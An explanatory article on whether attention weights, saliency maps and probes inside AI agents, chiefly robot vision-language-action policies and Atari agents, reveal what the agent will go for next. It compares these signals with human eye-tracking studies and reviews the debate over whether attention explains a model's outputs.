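# Whether attention and other internal signals reveal what an AI agent will go for next

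## What would it mean for an agent's internals to reveal its next target?

An AI agent is a program that acts step by step in some environment, for example by playing a game, filling in a web form or moving a robot arm. In most current agents, a neural network picks the actions, computing millions of intermediate numbers between input and action. Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute internally, have tried to use these numbers to predict what an agent will do, and in particular which object or subgoal it will go for next.

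For example, a robot arm might be about equally far from a bowl and a bottle when someone types "pick up the bowl". Half a second before the arm moves, its position doesn't show which object it will reach for, but its network has already processed the camera picture and the sentence. If the network's internal numbers differ between cases where the arm ends up at the bowl and cases where it ends up at the bottle, someone who records them could know the destination before the arm moves.

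Much of the interest in predicting an agent's next target comes from safety. Perales Valdes and Garg (2026) point out in *Editing the Goal* that a dangerous physical movement may be irreversible. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a collision filter for robot arms that steers the arm away from every object except its target, so the target has to be identified at every moment.

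### What there is to record before the arm moves

An agent's policy is the trained network that maps observations to actions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) writes π(s) = a for a deterministic policy, which assigns one action to each state, and π(a|s) for a stochastic policy, which assigns a probability to every possible action. If the policy partly draws its action at random, no internal signal recorded before the draw can predict that action correctly every time.

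The arm in the example needs a policy that takes in both language and images, such as a vision-language-action model (VLA). A VLA takes in camera images, a written instruction and usually the arm's own position, and outputs movements. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (Swann, Papillon and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical VLA as a backbone pretrained on images and text, joined to an "action expert" that turns the backbone's results into continuous motion.

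Many VLAs output an action chunk, a short sequence of movements produced in one go. Park and colleagues use π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence that many studies of this kind rely on. Each of its actions consists of six numbers for the change in the gripper's position and rotation, plus a command to open or close it. In the tests reported in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), π0.5 produced ten actions at a time and carried out five before taking new pictures. At twenty actions a second, the rate in Park and colleagues' tests, ten actions cover half a second. Anyone with access to the network can therefore read the next half second of movement directly from the chunk, without any interpretation. An internal signal is useful only if it predicts further ahead than that or identifies the object that the movement is aimed at.

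The backbone cuts each picture into patches and the instruction into word pieces, represents each one as a list of numbers (a token), and revises these lists layer by layer. π0.5 has 256 image tokens per camera, 18 layers and 2,048 numbers per token, so a single picture produces more than nine million of these numbers, called hidden activations. Swann and colleagues recorded hidden activations at the first time step of each episode, with both objects in view and the arm still in its starting pose, which is nearly the same situation as with the bowl and the bottle.

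A readout is any procedure that turns internal signals into a statement about the agent, such as "it will go for the bowl". Its input is usually attention weights, saliency maps or hidden activations.

### Attention weights

VLAs and language models are transformers, networks in which tokens exchange information through attention. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. For every token, a head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector, and it then mixes the values in proportions given by

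softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

Here Q holds the query vectors, K holds the key vectors, and d is the number of entries in each vector. The product QKᵀ gives one score for each pair of tokens, and dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d. The softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the results are positive and sum to one.

Suppose a token that will become part of the movement has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three image patches, the first of which shows the bowl. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the attention weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then passes on a blend of the three patches in those proportions. The average weight across three patches is 0.33, so the bowl patch gets about twice the average. Zhang and colleagues report attention as a multiple of the image average because the individual weights are tiny when there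 are hundreds of patches.

It matters which token the attention weights belong to. Park and colleagues compute the attention of the action tokens over the image patches, and reading one head this way takes them 0.8 milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues also look at the attention of the object's name, which shows which parts of the picture supply information to a word such as "bowl". These two sets of weights can differ in the same network at the same moment. Researchers also dispute whether a large weight from either kind of token means a large influence on the action.

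### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows which parts of an input most affect the output. It can be made with gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, or by covering a region of the input, running the network again and noting the difference. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) did something close to the second with whole objects. Painting background over the target object lowered π0.5's success rate by about 76 points on average. For OpenVLA, another widely studied VLA, covering the target lowered the success rate by 48 points, but covering the robot's own body lowered it by 69. A saliency map for OpenVLA might therefore be brightest on the robot's arm rather than on the target. A readout based on saliency has to separate the target from the other things that affect the output.

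### Linear probes

Hidden activations have no ready-made visualization, so researchers train a readout for them. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the basic method, which is to train a classifier to predict some property from a network's representations. For the bowl and the bottle, a researcher would record the activations **h** in a few hundred episodes, label each episode, and fit weights **w** and a constant *b* so that **w**·**h** + *b* is positive for "bowl" and negative for "bottle". The researcher would then test the classifier, called a linear probe, on new episodes. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) gives a reason to keep the probe this simple: a larger one may learn the task by itself, and its accuracy then reflects the probe's abilities more than the network's contents.

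A probe's results depend on which layer and tokens it reads, and even more on its training labels. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) maps a VLA in which the gripper's position is decodable from the first layer, while the target's position appears on the instruction tokens and the final tokens only between layers 12 and 21. A probe trained on the word in the instruction learns to recover that word. To predict the next target, it must be trained on labels that record which object the arm actually went for.

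Good results on ordinary runs can mislead even when the labels are right. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts*, fitted linear readouts to two VLAs to estimate how far a drawer stood open. On ordinary runs the average error was 4 to 6 millimetres. Then they changed the drawer's position and kept the arm's fixed, and the estimates moved by only 15 to 18 percent of the true distance. In an ordinary run the arm and the drawer move together, so a readout can do well by tracking the arm. (The pattern did not repeat with a free-standing mug, but there the readout was already poor on ordinary runs.)

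### Encoding, predicting and controlling

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the simulated tabletop benchmark behind many of the robot results. It has 130 tasks, each with a written instruction and 50 human demonstrations. Each of the ten LIBERO-Object tasks has a different target object. In LIBERO-Spatial, the target is one of two identical bowls that differ only in location. LIBERO-Goal keeps the same objects but changes the goal. Another 100 tasks mix these variations. Each LIBERO-Object scene normally comes with one instruction, so a policy can learn what to fetch from the look of the scene alone.

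That "internal signals reveal the target" can mean at least three things. The weakest is that a signal *encodes* the target, meaning that some readout can recover the target from it. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) put VLAs in familiar LIBERO-Object scenes and asked for an object other than the usual one, also visible and within reach. Linear probes on the instruction tokens recovered the requested object with essentially perfect accuracy, but the request was a poor guide to where the arm went. π0.5 went for the usual object in 86.5 percent of trials and the requested one in 13.0 percent, and the other three policies tested favored the usual object even more strongly.

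A signal *predicts* the pursued target if a readout fixed beforehand identifies the object the arm then goes for, in episodes not used to fit the readout. Park and colleagues make this kind of claim about a single attention head in π0.5. Their filter adds up that head's attention over recent frames, takes the object with the densest attention as the target if its lead is clear, and treats everything else as an obstacle. On the LIBERO-Spatial tasks with moving obstacles, collisions occurred in 29 percent of episodes with this filter and 62 percent with a filter that located the obstacle only once, at the start. The result is useful, but it is weak evidence of prediction because their filter also tracked the moving obstacles and the other did not. They also chose the head by how much of its attention fell on the object the task called for in four trial episodes. The head may well track where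 the arm is going, or it may track what the task demands and be right because π0.5 usually complies.

A signal *controls* the choice if changing it, with everything else held fixed, changes where the arm goes. Testing this requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the network's internals. Swann and colleagues ran a policy on "pick up the banana", copied the activations of the word "banana", and pasted them into a second run whose instruction was to pick up the apple. The planned movement could then turn towards the banana's position in the second run's scene, even when the banana had been on the other side in the first. So the copied activations specified the object, and the network computed its location from the new scene.

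Perales Valdes and Garg edited a robot's internal features and let it finish the task. In a LIBERO scene with one bowl on a stove and another on a cabinet, the instruction asked for the one on the stove. They kept the instruction and replaced only the internal features of the word "stove" with those of "wooden cabinet". The robot completed the cabinet task in 20 of 20 runs, and swaps of random features never had that effect in this scene. They made this edit just after the network's first layer, which is close to changing the word itself, though a similar edit at layer 5 still worked in 15 of 20 runs. The random swaps are an important comparison because a large enough edit can change a network's behaviour without revealing much about how it normally chooses. With another method of extracting features, random edits redirected the arm in up to 17 of 20 runs in some scenes, and those edits were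 typically 16 to 54 times as large as the change produced by actually changing the word.

None of these properties guarantees the next. Jiang and colleagues found encoding without prediction. A signal can also predict behavior without controlling it. For example, a car's brake lights predict that it will slow down, but it would still slow down if they were broken.

### The instructed target and the pursued target

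The instructed target is the object or goal that the instruction names. The pursued target is the one the agent goes for, and only later behaviour can establish it. Zhang and colleagues take it to be the object nearest to where the gripper first closes; Jiang and colleagues use a committed approach or an attempt to grasp. But in two of Zhang and colleagues' five tasks, the moved object happened to be where another task's object usually is, so the arm could have gone there out of habit. Excluding these cases removed about a third of π0.5's apparent successes at reaching the moved object.

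Standard benchmark runs rarely separate the instructed target from the pursued one, because a good policy follows its instructions. Jiang and colleagues measured a 98.2 percent success rate for π0.5 on LIBERO-Object with the original instructions. On those runs, a "readout" that ignored the network and repeated the instruction would identify the pursued target at least 98 percent of the time. So would one that ignored both the network and the instruction and named the usual target for the scene. A probe that scored 98 percent could be doing either of these or detecting the policy's choice, and more runs of the same kind would not show which. When the instruction is changed to a different object, repeating it is correct in 13 percent of π0.5's trials, while naming the usual object is correct in 86.5 percent. Zhang and colleagues create a similar separation by moving the requested object without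 changing the instruction, so that the object's current location differs from its previous one.

### Scoring a prediction

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, means little without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues' scenes hold six objects, so random guessing is right one time in six, and a probe with 85 percent accuracy looks excellent by comparison. But in their changed-instruction trials, a probe with that accuracy would do slightly worse than always naming the usual object.

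For yes-or-no questions, such as whether the arm is about to take the wrong object, researchers often report the AUC. This is the probability that the signal scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two bad runs score 0.9 and 0.6 and two good runs 0.7 and 0.2, the bad run scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, and the AUC is 0.75. (Liu and colleagues use the same abbreviation for something else, a summary of how well a robot learns a series of tasks.)

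An AUC alone does not show how early the signal works or where to set the alarm. Lead time is the time between a correct prediction or alarm and the event it concerns. Any accuracy figure should come with a lead time, because anyone watching can tell the target once an arm is two centimetres from the bowl. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless episodes in which an alarm goes off, and each false alarm causes a needless stop or takes up somebody's attention. The rate per episode can be much higher than the rate per step. A monitor that checks 300 steps per episode, and errs on one harmless step in a thousand independently of the others, will raise a false alarm in about 26 percent of harmless episodes.

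## Does gaze point to the next object, in people and in machines built to have one?

Human gaze is a fairly good guide to what a person's hands will do next, and heat maps of a network's attention are easy to read as a kind of gaze. How far the comparison holds depends on what links gaze to action in people and whether a network has a similar link. The fairest systems to compare with people are the game-playing agents and robot policies that several research groups have built with a gaze-like part.

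### Eye-tracking in everyday tasks

In *The roles of vision and eye movements in the control of activities*, Land, Mennie and Rusted (1999) had three people each make a cup of tea in a university kitchen. A head-mounted camera recorded the scene and where the person was looking, to within about one degree, and a second camera filmed the person from across the room. The participants had seen the kitchen once before, but the kettle, teapot and other objects had since been moved, so everyone had to search a little.

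The recordings contained 137 actions on objects, such as lifting the kettle or turning on the tap. On average, the eyes landed on an object 0.56 seconds before the first sign that a hand was moving towards it, and most leads were between zero and one second. The eyes moved to the next object about 0.61 seconds before the hands had finished with the current one. Fewer than 5 percent of fixations, the pauses between eye movements, fell on something irrelevant. Half a second is about the length of one π0.5 action chunk, so human gaze gives no more advance notice than the movements π0.5 has already generated, but it has the advantage of picking out an object.

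These lead times come from starting with an action and looking back for the first glance at its object. They don't show how often a glance at an object leads to its use, which an observer would need to know to predict the next action. While filling the kettle, one participant made 12 fixations on the kettle, three on the sink, four more on the kettle while taking off the lid, three on the taps, four on the stream of water and one on a sink tidy, the only object irrelevant to the task. The sink and the water were places to bring the kettle to, and an observer would have to know the stage of the task to tell them apart from things to pick up.

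People also glance at objects they will need only later, and researchers call these glances look-ahead fixations. *In what ways do eye movements contribute to everyday activities?* (Land and Hayhoe, 2001) sorts fixations into four roles: directing the hand to a target, guiding one object towards another, checking a condition such as whether the kettle is full, and locating something for future use. In the tea-making recordings, Land and colleagues could assign roughly a third of all fixations on objects to one of these roles. Look-ahead fixations reveal something about a person's plan, but a readout that took every fixated object to be the next target would be wrong in these cases.

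Land and Hayhoe also argue that, at the beginning of each action, the system that moves the eyes receives the identity of the required object and information about its location. If that is right, the person has chosen the object before looking at it, and gaze predicts the choice without controlling it. Gaze isn't always the first outward sign of the choice. In the 42 percent of tea-making actions that involved moving the whole body, the trunk started to move 0.61 seconds before the eyes reached the object, and so more than a second before the hand moved. A turning trunk shows the person's direction but doesn't identify the object, though anyone can see it without an eye tracker.

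### When the lead shrinks or disappears

The half-second lead applies to practised, self-paced activity. Land and colleagues cite earlier studies of single pointing and reaching movements, in which the eyes led the hand by less than 0.2 seconds. In their own recordings, one participant was putting the lid on a full kettle when someone pointed out that he was making tea for one. He turned back, looked at the water and began to remove the lid, all within 0.1 seconds. An observer would most want warning when a new instruction changes the plan, but this single episode suggests that gaze gives little warning then.

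In *Cognitive load affects gaze dynamics during real-world tasks*, Martinez-Cedillo, Gavrila and colleagues (2025) had people make tea and sandwiches while counting backwards by ones or threes, and reported that the mental load affected their gaze. In *The eyes have it*, Forde, Rusted and colleagues recorded the eye movements of a patient, FK, as he made tea. FK had action disorganisation syndrome, which badly muddles everyday sequences of actions. Many aspects of his eye movements were relatively normal, but unlike healthy volunteers he did not glance ahead at objects he was about to use, and he looked more often at irrelevant ones. FK is only one patient, but his case suggests that a gaze readout calibrated on orderly behaviour may be unreliable when behaviour goes wrong.

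People can also attend to something without looking at it, as when they keep their eyes on one word of a page and notice movement at the edge of the room. This is called covert attention. Drivers on winding roads rarely look at the stretch just in front of the car, but they evidently use it, because in a simple simulator they kept their lane position badly when only the distant road was visible. People also look at things they are trying to avoid. One driver passing a cyclist on a bend switched his gaze between the cyclist and the inside edge of the road, spending about half a second on each, and kept steering by the edge.

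Land reviews studies like these in *Eye movements and the control of actions in everyday life* and concludes that the eyes are proactive and typically seek the information an action requires. That information often comes from the next object, which is why gaze predicts that object as well as it does, but it can also come from an obstacle or a water level.

### A game-playing agent that must look

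The closest machine counterpart to an eye is an older design. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 57 Atari video games. One part of the network turns each frame into a grid of 27 by 20 locations. A second part chooses the actions. It issues four queries based on its state after the previous frame, and each query returns a weighted sum of the values on the grid, as in a transformer's attention head. Besides its previous action and reward, this second part receives only the four sums, and a location with a weight near zero adds almost nothing to them.

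The agents were trained only on the game score, so neither human gaze nor labelled objects shaped their attention. Despite the bottleneck, they outscored two agents without it, with a median of 407 percent compared with 284.5 percent for the better of the two, on a scale where 100 is human performance.

Mott and colleagues tested the agent by pasting an extra fish into the picture in Seaquest, a submarine shooting game, at a time and place where no fish appears during training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. Because the fish existed only in the picture, the shot didn't remove it, and the agent turned back and fired again. Attention therefore matched the pursued target outside the training conditions. The bottleneck makes it plausible that attention contributed to this behaviour, since information about the fish could affect the agent's actions only through it.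 But this is a single illustrated example, with no count of how often the agent went for the object it attended to.

In other games, the agent's attention was often away from its next destination. In Ms. Pac-Man, it ran along several possible paths ahead of the player, including paths that the agent then avoided because of a ghost. In Space Invaders, it rested on spots to either side of the ship, which Mott and colleagues call "trip wires", and the agent dodged when a bullet crossed one of them. An observer who expected the agent to go where its attention was strongest would have been wrong in both games.

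The prediction also depends on which of the four attention maps the observer reads. Mott and colleagues made saliency maps of a Ms. Pac-Man frame by blurring small areas one at a time. The areas that most affected the action probabilities matched the map from one attention head, which followed the path the agent was about to take. A second head covered longer possible routes and mainly affected the agent's estimate of its future score. The first head would better predict the next move, but the comparison rests on example frames and gives no accuracy or lead time.

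Mott and colleagues caution that the maps don't necessarily fully explain a decision. One reason is that the part of the network that produces the grid mixes information between neighbouring locations and carries it over from earlier frames. The values at a spot that is bright on the map can therefore include information about a ghost that is or was nearby.

### Training a robot's attention to resemble gaze

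Recent work on VLAs leaves the whole picture available and only nudges attention towards useful places. Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, nudge it towards places where a person would look. Robot datasets rarely include eye-tracking, so they run a separate model over the training videos to estimate human gaze, average its heat maps over neighbouring frames, including later ones, and convert the result into a share *G* for each image patch. The training loss becomes

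L = L_action + λ · D_KL(G ‖ S)

Here *S* is the attention from a summary of the instruction to the image patches in the last layer of the vision-language backbone. The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the attention and gaze distributions are equal and grows when attention is low where gaze is high. The weight λ sets how much this term counts relative to imitating the demonstrated movements.

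With λ at 0.001, average success on four groups of LIBERO tasks rose from 82.0 to 90.8 percent. With λ at 0.01, success was 82.2 percent, about the same as without gaze matching. With λ at 10, which forced the policy to match human gaze closely, it fell to 41.6 percent. Either the useful places to look differ for a robot and a person, or matching human gaze so closely interfered with learning the movements.

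Pani and Yang also compared the estimated gaze with the tracked gaze of people who watched simulation videos with the task instructions in mind. The 64 regions people looked at most overlapped 82.3 percent with the model's top 64. But these people were only watching, while the tea-makers whose gaze led by half a second were using their own hands. Since the action part of the policy can draw on every image token, the arm's movement doesn't have to depend on the trained attention. Pani and Yang evaluate that attention by task success and by how focused it looks, and don't test whether it identifies the object the arm then goes for.

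Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActGaze*, use no human gaze at all. They first train π0.5 on a task, then blur a small block of the picture and record how much worse the policy becomes at predicting the demonstrated movement:

r(S) = L_action(picture with region S blurred) − L_action(original picture)

A small added network, the gaze head, learns to predict from the unblurred picture which regions have a high *r*. Zhu and colleagues then train the policy further so that the attention of its action tokens more closely matches the gaze head's map. As in Pani and Yang's method, this only biases the attention, so the policy can still use the rest of the picture.

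On four real-robot tasks that needed high precision, such as plugging in a 24-pin connector, the number of successes rose from 154 to 183 out of 200 trials. Zhu and colleagues also compared the maps with regions that annotators had marked as relevant to the current step, which were the object or its grasping area at first and the opening or socket later. The share of attention inside these regions rose from 16.3 to 35.7 percent, and the gaze head's map reached 40.3 percent.

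This comes closer than Pani and Yang's evaluation to testing whether gaze shows the next target, because the marked region changes with the stage of the task. However, the annotators marked what each step called for, and each task had one thing to pick up and one place to put it. If a robot had reached for something else, a map fixed on the correct object would still have scored well. The training has a similar limit, because *r* measures what matters for predicting the demonstrator's movement and doesn't take the policy's own mistakes into account. Zhu and colleagues add that the gaze inherits the biases of the policy it was derived from, and that blurring can disturb a policy just by making the picture unusual.

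### Reading the instruction as it arrives

Park, Jeong and Gong (2026) designed *Premover* to let a robot start moving before its user has finished speaking. Its focus map scores each image patch by its best match among the words heard so far. They keep the underlying VLA frozen and train the map to match the outline of the object to be picked up, then, from shortly after the gripper closes, the outline of the destination. If the words so far don't identify the relevant object or destination, the correct map is blank. A separate "readiness gate" determines when the robot has heard enough to begin.

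On LIBERO with π0.5, at a normal speaking rate, this cut the average time per task from 8.17 to 7.49 seconds, with success nearly unchanged at 97.6 percent. Most of the benefit seems to come from the gate. In a test with Nvidia's VLA GR00T-N1.7, starting immediately gave 58.4 percent success. Adding the gate raised that to 92.2 percent, and then adding the focus map raised it to 93.8 percent.

The robot's movements don't normally depend on the focus map. The map is used mainly when the robot has gripped an object and the destination is still unknown. The system then dims the picture outside each candidate region in turn, computes a movement for each version, and carries out only the first few actions on which all the movements agree. This method relies on a claim about control, that emphasising a region can change the planned movement. Park, Jeong and Gong test that claim only through the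 speed and success of the whole system.

A LIBERO-Spatial instruction takes 5.8 seconds to deliver at speaking speed, and the focus map can settle on an object before the instruction ends. But a human listener who could see the table would know the instructed target just as soon. Park, Jeong and Gong also don't compare the map with the object the arm goes for on runs where the two might differ. In Jiang and colleagues' changed-instruction trials, π0.5 mostly went for the usual object, so a map that perfectly marked the instructed object would have been wrong about the arm's target most of the time.

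### An internal statement of intent

In *Act with Intent*, Lee, Mo and Han (2026) train a VLA to represent the purpose of its next stretch of behaviour. During training, a teacher model receives the instruction and about 1.6 seconds of a demonstration, and infers what the movement achieves. The VLA receives only the start of that stretch, and eight vectors added in the middle of its action decoder learn to match the teacher's hidden activations. The teacher isn't needed after training.

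Lee and colleagues trained a text decoder to turn these intent vectors into sentences about the purpose of the movement. They scored the objects named in the sentences by F1, which is high only if a sentence names the right objects and few wrong ones. A perfect score is 1. The intent vectors scored 0.693, while a later set of vectors, trained specifically to match the teacher's written statement, scored only 0.314. The readable information was therefore in the middle of the decoder and had been partly lost, or had changed form, by the end.

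The score of 0.693 measures a kind of forecast, because the statement concerns the next 1.6 seconds, which the policy hasn't seen. But the correct answers are the teacher's statements about demonstrations, in which the demonstrator followed the instruction. The score therefore doesn't show whether the decoded sentence would name the right object when the policy goes for something other than the instructed object.

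Lee and colleagues have better evidence that the policy uses its intent vectors. In half of the training updates, they blocked the action tokens' direct access to the picture and instruction, so this information had to come through the intent vectors. The direct route is open in normal operation, but setting the intent vectors to zero still cut success on four simulated tasks from 85.5 to 45.5 percent, below the 61.5 percent of a policy trained without them. The remaining successes show that the policy can often act without them.

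Lee and colleagues also edited the content of the intent, together with the vectors computed from it. Inserting the average pattern for a different task lowered success to 45.2 percent, compared with 84.5 percent when they inserted the pattern for the same task. The content clearly matters, but a robot's failure to pick up the carrot doesn't show that it went for something else. Edits to the stage of the task were more informative. When the researchers inserted the pattern for a late stage into the spoon task, the robot skipped the grasp, moved to the towel and pressed down with an empty gripper. The inserted pattern seems to have controlled the next subgoal, but this evidence comes from illustrated runs. The edits were also rough, since even inserting the pattern for the correct stage left success at only 32 to 70 percent on three of the tasks.

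### What eyes have that networks lack

Human vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, so a person has to look directly at a label to read it or at a lid to see exactly where it fits. Gaze is informative about action because people can look at only one place at a time and often need this detail to guide their hands.

Most networks have no such restriction. π0.5 takes in the whole camera picture at uniform resolution, and every layer can use all of it. Its many attention heads produce different maps at once, so no single map is equivalent to gaze. Even if one head gives the bottle no weight, another can still pick it up, or an earlier layer may already have copied information about the bottle into other tokens. Mott and colleagues' design removes many of these alternative routes by making the weighted sums the only path from the picture to the action. The two methods that train a VLA's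 attention leave the routes open, so the bottle may still have shaped the movement even when the map falls on the bowl.

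## Why is a high attention weight weak evidence about what drives an action?

In 2019, researchers in language processing tested whether high attention weights explain how a network classifies a text, and they disagreed about the results. The disagreement matters for agents because most of the reasons for doubt also apply to robot policies, along with some that did not apply to the simpler networks of 2019.

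### The dispute over text classifiers

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention explains an output, moving the attention elsewhere should change the output. Most of their networks read a text in both directions, computed a vector for each word, and used attention weights to combine these vectors into one, from which a final layer produced the answer. In one example, a network gave a film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, with much of its attention on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace kept the word vectors fixed, searched for other weights, and found a set that emphasised "was" instead and produced the same 0.01.

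They repeated the search on many texts, looking for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the predicted probabilities by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference between weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights with no overlap, and they often got close to that maximum. Even shuffling the weights at random often had little effect on the predictions. Moving the attention did change the prediction for hospital notes on diabetic patients, probably because a few words in those notes reveal the diagnosis.

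Jain and Wallace also compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. For film reviews, the rank correlation (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with deletion. The correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 when they used a network that processed each word separately before the attention step. Much of the mismatch therefore seems to arise because the original network mixes information between words before it computes attention.

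Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a less demanding claim, that the weights show which inputs to the attention layer matter, leaving aside everything before that layer. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the classification changed. In networks that attended over the sentences of a document, usually ten or fewer, the classification changed in only about 9 to 14 percent of cases. Redundancy explains part of this, since a question about sports may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic.

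Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of weight until the decision changed, and compared this with removing them in order of gradient. In every network that mixed information between words before applying attention, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. Still, removing the item with the largest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, and in networks without prior mixing the attention order did about as well as the gradient order.

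Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had treated the weights as free numbers to be set separately for each text. In a real network, a trained component computes them. The average film review has 179 words, which leaves 179 weights to adjust and a single output number to preserve, so it is no surprise that alternatives exist. A fair rival would be a whole trained network that attends differently on every text and still gives the same answers. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained such rivals with the loss

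L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

The first term is the distance between the predictions of the rival *a* and the original *b*. The second rewards the rival for attending differently, and λ sets the size of that reward. On film reviews, one rival's attention differed from the original's by 0.41 out of a maximum of 0.69, and its F1 score was 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. So a whole network can learn a different attention pattern and still give the same answers. But for a given change in the predictions, the patterns were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found for individual texts.

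Wiegreffe and Pinter also passed the weights to a simpler network that handled each word on its own. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original network's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with a rival's weights. The original attention had evidently picked out words that are informative on their own, which the rival's had not. On hospital notes about anaemia, however, the rival's weights worked just as well as the original's. They also found that some test tasks hardly needed attention. On one set of news articles, forcing all weights to be equal lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so changing the attention on that task could not reveal much.

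The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that a model can make the same predictions with different attention weights, and they advised against treating an attention map as the only faithful account of a decision. Jain and Wallace's broader claim, that attention provides no meaningful explanation, does not hold in general, because trained attention weights carry real information about which words matter. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites a later argument that whether attention explains a prediction depends heavily on the language task. An attention map can therefore suggest which input drove an output, but establishing that requires a further experiment.

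The dispute was about whether attention explains what a model does. Attention could still predict where a robot's arm will go without causing the movement, just as brake lights predict that a car will slow down without slowing it. But an observer who doesn't know why attention and movement are correlated has little reason to expect the correlation to hold in an unfamiliar scene.

### How weight and influence come apart in a transformer

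Because an attention head adds up weighted vectors, an input's effect also depends on how long its vector is. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the head's output as

y = Σⱼ αⱼ f(xⱼ)

Here αⱼ is the weight of input *j* and f(xⱼ) is its vector after the head has transformed it. The length of their product, ‖αⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, measures the input's contribution. In the earlier example with three image patches, the bowl patch had a weight of 0.67 and the bottle patch 0.24. Suppose the bowl's vector has length 0.1 and the bottle's has length 2. The bowl then contributes 0.067 and the bottle 0.48. The bottle contributes about seven times as much as the bowl, even though the bowl is almost three times as bright on the map.

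Gaps this large are unusual. In BERT, a widely studied language model, the vector lengths typically lay within 22 percent of the average for their head, but in the most variable head the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest. Even a long vector may have little effect, because another long vector can point in the opposite direction and cancel it, and later layers may not use what a head has added.

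BERT consistently gives large weights to commas, full stops and the marker that separates two passages, but Kobayashi and colleagues found that these tokens contribute little because their vectors are short. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. A head's weights must sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is useful, and placing it on a token with a short vector has little effect on the output. In a robot policy, a patch of bare table could absorb weight in the same way and would then look important on the attention map.

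Information has also already moved between tokens by the time a late layer computes its attention. Suppose an early layer leaves a table patch holding half its own content and half the bowl's. If an action token later gives a weight of 0.8 to that patch and 0.2 to the bowl patch, the bowl accounts for 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6 of what the token collects. Yet the attention map would show the table as four times as important as the bowl.

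In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) compared attention weights with each word's effect on a model's prediction. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". They blanked out each word in turn and recorded how much the predicted probability changed. The first layer's attention had a rank correlation of 0.69 with these effects, but in the other five layers the correlation was between −0.11 and 0.29.

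Abnar and Zuidema's correction, attention rollout, does the table-and-bowl calculation for every path through the network. It first adjusts the attention matrix *W* of each layer for the content that a token keeps from the layer before:

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

The identity matrix *I* represents each token's link to itself. Multiplying these matrices through all the layers estimates how much each original input contributes to each final token. In the last layer, this raised the correlation with the blanking effects from 0.29 to 0.71. The improvement did not carry over to a pretrained model that judged the sentiment of sentences, where neither raw attention nor rollout had a correlation above 0.13 with gradients.

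Researchers still use and debate rollout. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) treats it as closer than gradient methods to how information travels through a vision transformer, and tests whether it identifies the pixels the model uses. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) cautions that rollout describes only the propagation encoded in its own matrices, not how the hidden activations change. Rollout leaves out vector lengths and the processing layers between the attention layers.

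The 0.5 *I* in the formula represents a path that a plain attention map omits. Each layer adds its results to what a token already contains, so the existing content bypasses the attention heads unchanged. An action token may have picked up the bowl's location in layer 8 and still hold it in layer 12, where a head's weight falls on something else. A robot could therefore attend to one place and reach for another.

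### Blurring the screen in Atari games

Saliency maps made by disturbing the input avoid these problems, because they measure the effect on the output through all routes at once. Greydanus and colleagues (2018) developed the version that many studies of Atari agents use. It blurs a small patch of the frame, runs the network on the altered frame and computes

S = ½ ‖z(I) − z(I′)‖²

Here *I* is the original frame, *I′* is the blurred one and *z* is the list of scores that the network converts into action probabilities. Repeating this across the frame gives a map that is bright wherever blurring changes the scores a lot. The same procedure can map where blurring changes the agent's estimate of its future score.

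If a ghost is bright on such a map, blurring it changes the scores for the available actions. The brightness doesn't show whether the agent is chasing the ghost, fleeing from it or using it as a landmark. Blurring can also disturb the network, as in Zhu and colleagues' method.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers had used saliency maps, including attention maps, to interpret game-playing agents. In a set of 90 papers, they found 46 claims about agents' behaviour, all from 11 of the papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation, but only three came with further experimental evidence. One claim was that a racing agent "celebrates in advance" when it has nearly completed its goal, and another was that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Both seem hard to refute with any experimental result. The 46 claims also include the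 "trip wires" that Mott and colleagues described in Space Invaders.

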